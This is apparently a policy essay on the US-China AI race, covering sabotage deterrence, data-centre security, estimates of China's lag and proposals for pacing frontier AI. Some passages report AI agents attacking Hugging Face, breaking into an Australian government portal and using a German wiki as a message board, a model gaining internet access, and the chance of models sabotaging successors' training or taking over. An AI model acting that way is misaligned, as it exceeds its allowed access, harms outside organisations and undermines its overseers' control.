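5. Threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI.

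Security against spies would make the first two steps much harder. The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used to represent the case for racing can illustrate the effect on deterrence. Racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose a sabotaged project is worth 0. If the rival's sabotage would succeed 40% of the time, racing alone is worth 2.4 on average, which is less than mutual restraint, so the country holds back. If security cuts the chance to 20%, racing alone is worth 3.2, so the country races. Better defences therefore make a country less cautious if it would be tempted to race without the threat of sabotage.

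Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. If only the United States protected its projects, China might conclude that the Americans were preparing to race, and might attack while it still could.

But securing a model's weights would not make a project safe from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would probably concentrate a project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single strike. China could therefore still stop an American project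 with Level 5 security, but only by more violent means. That threat could deter the United States just as well, but if deterrence failed, the result would be closer to war.

There are also reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage restrains anyone now. American companies have kept speeding up since the paper appeared in 2025, including in their use of AI to build better AI. A government would also have to recognise the dangerous stage of a project in time, but much of the self-improvement work could happen in data centres that also serve ordinary customers.

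The same vulnerability may discourage a country from trying to get far ahead, but in a close race it also encourages each side to strike first. Thiergart's *Security* gives this as a reason to protect American data centres even if China has caught up and has little left to steal. If the two countries were level when AI began to automate AI research, she expects each would have a much stronger incentive to sabotage the other. Nobody knows whether a project that lost a few weeks at that point could catch up.

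Opponents of the strictest security still want much better protection than companies have. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who would leak a model for ideological reasons, because they consider public release of a model that could help build weapons a greater danger than theft by China. That corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3 or 4, and OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly no higher than level 3. Improvements up to that point would do little to hide a project from a superpower, so they should not make China much more afraid. The case that better security favours neither racing nor caution is therefore strongest for the protection companies still lack and weakest for level 5.

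## Can a lead be spent on alignment work, and has any been?

People who want an American lead for the sake of safety expect the leader to use part of that lead to slow down. The United States could probably slow down for some months, perhaps a year, before China overtook it. So far American companies have delayed parts of their work by a few weeks, mostly after accidents. Forecasters expect the longest planned delay to postpone dangerous AI by only a few days.

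### Getting ahead in order to slow down

Under this plan, a country first develops AI quickly and gets well ahead. Later, when its systems become dangerous, it slows down and moves researchers and compute to alignment, letting its rival close some of the gap. Aschenbrenner describes one version, a six-month pause in the middle of rapid AI self-improvement.

Slowing down too early can leave alignment researchers with little to learn from. In his September essay, Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei believes one or two extra years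 before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

But a leader that waits has to recognise when to stop waiting. The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing at about the point where AI fully automates software engineering, meaning that a company would rather dismiss all its human engineers than give up AI. Its forecasters' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and the forecasters disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would be clearly good or roughly neutral. Governments know less and would find it even harder to choose the date.

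The group also describes two ways a plan to wait could end with no slowdown. The government might change its mind, or AI might already have passed more dangerous points by the time everyone agreed it had reached the chosen one.

Each decision to put off a pause can look sensible even when the overall policy is reckless. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a company's next improvement makes its AI too dangerous to handle. The company has a 90% chance of getting through one more month safely, but if it continues for a year, it has a 72% chance of building such an AI. Each month it also has a reason to continue, because more fast work may extend the lead and produce models that help more with safety research. Trump, who was confident in September that America led by a lot, gave the lead as a reason not to slow down.

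The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies and the government practise imposing mild limits now, so that they know how to impose strict ones later. It would save most of the slowdown for the period when AI is improving itself, when the risk is highest and the models are most useful for alignment research. That is also when a rival could gain most from a few months of American restraint.

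### How far behind are Chinese models?

A country that intends to use up its lead has to measure it. The usual method is to take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests, find when an American model first reached that score, and count the months between. If a Chinese model released in December matches a score that an American model first reached in September, the gap is three months.

Recent estimates range from about four to nine months. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

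Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its index, which combines many tests. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a possible gap of up to nine months because of chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

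The measured size of the American lead depends on the test. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, revised its index in October, adding practical software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-placed Chinese model, fell from fourth in the world to twelfth. It scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 thinks the new index is fairer, because the ability to work alone for a long time on hard problems matters more than the ability to answer questions. If so, the older tests understated the American lead.

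Release dates can also mislead, because companies choose when to sell a model and can keep stronger ones to themselves for months. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, only seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. Its test scores seemed to show that China had caught up, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* disputes this.

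A month of lead also gives a larger advantage in capability when AI improves faster. According to the same essay, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead has models that can complete tasks twice as long as its rival's models can, and a leader seven months ahead has models that can complete tasks 3.4 times as long. If progress were twice as fast, a seven-month lead would mean tasks more than 11 times as long.

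### The gap if the United States slowed down

These figures describe the gap while both countries work at full speed, which is not quite what a government needs to decide on pacing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

They divide the ability of Chinese models into two parts. The *homegrown* part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The *US-derived* part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return from American companies, and training tasks that Chinese companies buy from American suppliers. It also includes the help Chinese engineers get from using American models. If American companies slowed down, most of the US-derived part would slow too. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves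 attention because it probably contributes a lot and American companies can do something about it.

Nobody has measured the two parts, but there is evidence that the second is large. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, China tries to make up for its shortage of chips through espionage, through distillation, and by getting more chips, whether by smuggling them, renting them abroad or making them. A Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements, found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train their models on the output of American ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs*, 2026).

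The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped improving their models altogether, China would need about a year to catch up. Since it puts the present lead at four to eight months, it must expect China to progress at between a third and two thirds of its normal speed without new American work to copy. That makes a large difference to how long a slowdown could last. For a lead of six months, the time until China draws level is:

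| American speed during the slowdown | If China keeps its full speed | If China falls to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter of full speed | 8 months | 24 months |
| Half of full speed | 12 months | Never |
| Three quarters of full speed | 24 months | Never |

The last column is probably too optimistic for the early months, because Chinese developers could keep distilling the American models already on sale until their own were nearly as good. After that they would have to find the next improvements themselves, so relying on American work makes it harder for China to overtake than to catch up.

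According to *America First*, pacing American models would probably also slow the open models that developers elsewhere publish. The essay adds that a company can delay the release of new abilities while slowing its internal research much less. Delaying release would protect the lead from distillation, but it would not reduce the danger of losing control of AI inside the company.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

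The fullest argument that a lead can be spent on alignment work is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026). Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only how it would affect American power. Under the pacing Parrack has in mind, companies would keep selling and using AI.

Parrack first argues that pacing might slow companies little or not at all, because rushing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Besides attacking Hugging Face, its agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and used a German software wiki as a message board. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of this, though nobody can say how much. A slowdown also gives companies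 time to secure their models, and they can't count on keeping any lead unless they do.

The main argument is that the United States' lead in compute is large enough to take years to erase, while a lead in models might last only months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Astral Codex Ten put the ratio at ten in November 2025, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the total and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six.

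More compute means faster research, because a company can run more experiments at once and employ more AI systems as researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so doubling the compute does not double the speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5, and applying the same rule to smaller amounts shows how much compute the American company could spare:

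| American research compute, compared with the Chinese company's | Share of the American company's advantage in use | Research speed, compared with the Chinese company's |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times |
| Equal | 29% | Equal |

So the American company could give 43% of its research compute to safety and security and still increase its lead, or give 71% and keep pace. This holds only if chips are what limits progress. China has plenty of good ideas and skilled researchers, and if either matters more than chips, extra chips add less speed.

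Other figures suggest that 3.5 is a cautious estimate for some pairs of companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba have far more money than those two.

Parrack adds that compute is useful even when the two countries' models are equally capable. With nine times the chips, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, enough to assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker. This point is weaker, because an attacker may need to find only one vulnerability that the defenders missed, and China may be better at putting AI to work in factories.

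### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack raises three objections to the compute argument. One is that China might combine its companies' chips in a single project while American companies remain competitors. If three equal Chinese companies did so, each American company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only about 1.1 times as fast, which leaves almost nothing to spare for safety.

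The United States as a whole would still be far ahead. By Parrack's figures, if China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. So pooling would mainly be a problem for American companies that slowed down separately. Those companies might need to cooperate, and Amodei notes that some useful kinds of cooperation are legally difficult without government support.

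Another objection is that export controls might fail. The Institute for Progress projections that Alexander cites suggest that the United States would add only about twice as much compute as China in a year of unrestricted chip sales. If the ratio of total American to Chinese compute eventually fell from nine to two, and each American company's advantage shrank in proportion, a leading American company would have about 0.8 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and so would have no compute lead that would allow it to slow down.

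The controls are unlikely to last for ever. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the United States, expects China to build its own advanced chip industry in the long run and to reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years". Rhodium Group thinks American policy will probably settle somewhere between trading the controls away and enforcing them fully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to restrain China. If the advantage is going to shrink anyway, the United States gains little by saving it, and pacing is easiest while the controls still work.

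The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. They would keep their chips and staff, so a slowdown that only shifted compute to other uses would be easy to reverse. But someone would have to notice the danger in time. Estimates of the gap between the two countries differ by a factor of about two even for models that companies sell openly, and they would miss a secret Chinese project. A cautious government would have to speed up well before China drew level, so it could use only part of its lead.

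### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project has worked out how the government could impose a slowdown on American companies. It proposes starting with the simplest measure and moving to better ones as officials gain experience:

1. A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. Companies could, for instance, have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute. A company might have to use 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
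3. A limit on which AI can do AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger at each company, and the government might require it to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group recommends that the government choose either the second or the third option. Under the second, companies would have to publish their safety research. Otherwise a company could label ordinary research as safety work, and regulators could not easily tell the difference. Having to publish would discourage this, because competitors would share the benefit of research the company had paid for. The third option would keep the newest models from helping to train their successors, because they might sabotage the training.

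The group prefers the fourth option if officials can make it work, because it slows a company only when its work is dangerous. But it would depend on assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for favourable estimates. A government could also use it to punish a company it disliked.

The group gives an example of how much a slowdown might achieve. Suppose that AI at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI takes over. If the United States limited risk while staying ahead of China, it might reduce that chance to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why people who accept them want the slowdown and still consider it far from enough. The group thinks an agreement with China could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year if the United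 States acted alone.

### What companies have done

Much of the pressure to slow down has come from people who work at AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and rules that governments would need to slow down AI that builds better AI. The letter did not commit any company to slowing down.

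In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so that others could check its promises. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the call to slow down (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

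OpenAI paused work twice, each time after its systems had misbehaved. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In late September it also cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. The halts gave OpenAI time to improve its containment, so they improved safety somewhat. But the company chose neither date in advance, and pausing to repair a failure is different from deciding to use a lead.

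The government has imposed a delay too. In June, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. This limited what the companies could sell but did not stop them from developing new models.

The clearest case of a company choosing to give up part of its lead came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. No specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models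 more capable.

Amodei also proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing more generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period like Anthropic's, but of 60 to 90 days. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Under that condition, America can slow down only as much as its lead allows. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it hasn't.

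### Why six weeks became two or three days

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay into their model of AI progress. Lifland reports that in the model, the delay postponed dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of its length, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is small because the delay stops only the large run. Anthropic's staff and AI systems can still run smaller experiments, find better training methods and improve the models they already have. When the large run starts in January, it will benefit from whatever they have learned in the meantime. A company that wanted to delay dangerous abilities by six weeks would have to hold back all of this work, including the growing share done by AI systems.

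Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, and each delay slows work on the next one. But research can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

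Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, a cap on the share of compute that companies use to make their models more capable. The modelled effects are:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | 37 days until superintelligence |
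| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 15% cap on compute for new abilities, from January 2027 | About a year until AI progress speeds up sharply |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because they refer to different milestones. They also all depend on one group's model of a process nobody has seen, and other assumptions could change the numbers a great deal. Still, only the cap comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up something more lasting.

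### A company's lead and a country's lead

The United States' lead over China is larger than any company's lead over its American competitors. On the index that 祁 discusses, Anthropic's best model scores 65, OpenAI's and Google's best score 62, and the best Chinese model scores 47. If only Anthropic slowed down, American competitors would pass it long before any Chinese company did. The United States would keep almost all of its lead, and the world would be little safer, because another company would build the most capable AI nearly as soon.

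This makes it hard for a company to carry out the plan even if it wants to. Amodei defends Anthropic's position near the front by arguing that the leading company has the most influence on how carefully others work. Candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in adopting it. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have somewhat less of this influence without leading. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's efforts to stay in front push others to go faster while the practices it spreads are still inadequate.

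One remedy is a rule that binds every company, and another is to let companies prove that they are holding back. Larsen and Dean suggest that each company publish how it divides its compute and have an auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts research on new abilities from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Its competitors could see the change and might follow, and the extra customers would help pay for the slowdown. Auditors would have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from other research, which is difficult when much of it both makes models more capable and serves other purposes.

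### Do the companies want to slow down for profit?

A leading company has a commercial interest in limits that preserve the current ranking. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the company's measures in November. Chinese commentators similarly say that the United States wants to freeze the race while it is winning.

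One morning's share price is weak evidence, because Anthropic's shares had moved sharply in both directions since it went public that month. Companies also have commercial reasons both for and against a slowdown. Nvidia, whose head opposes one, sells more chips when AI companies race. OpenAI and xAI had less of a lead to protect than Anthropic, but their heads still supported pacing. A slowdown could make AI safer even if every company had a selfish motive, though that motive is a reason to let outsiders set the terms.

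What a company has given up is a better test of its seriousness, and here the critics have a stronger case. Anthropic chose a 14-day waiting period for itself while proposing that the law require 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Häggström had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the offer was closer to 85.

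Anthropic can answer that it asks for a law because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors every day. That is a fair reason for the difference between 14 days and 60, but it also means the size of any real slowdown depends on the government, and the administration has refused to impose one.
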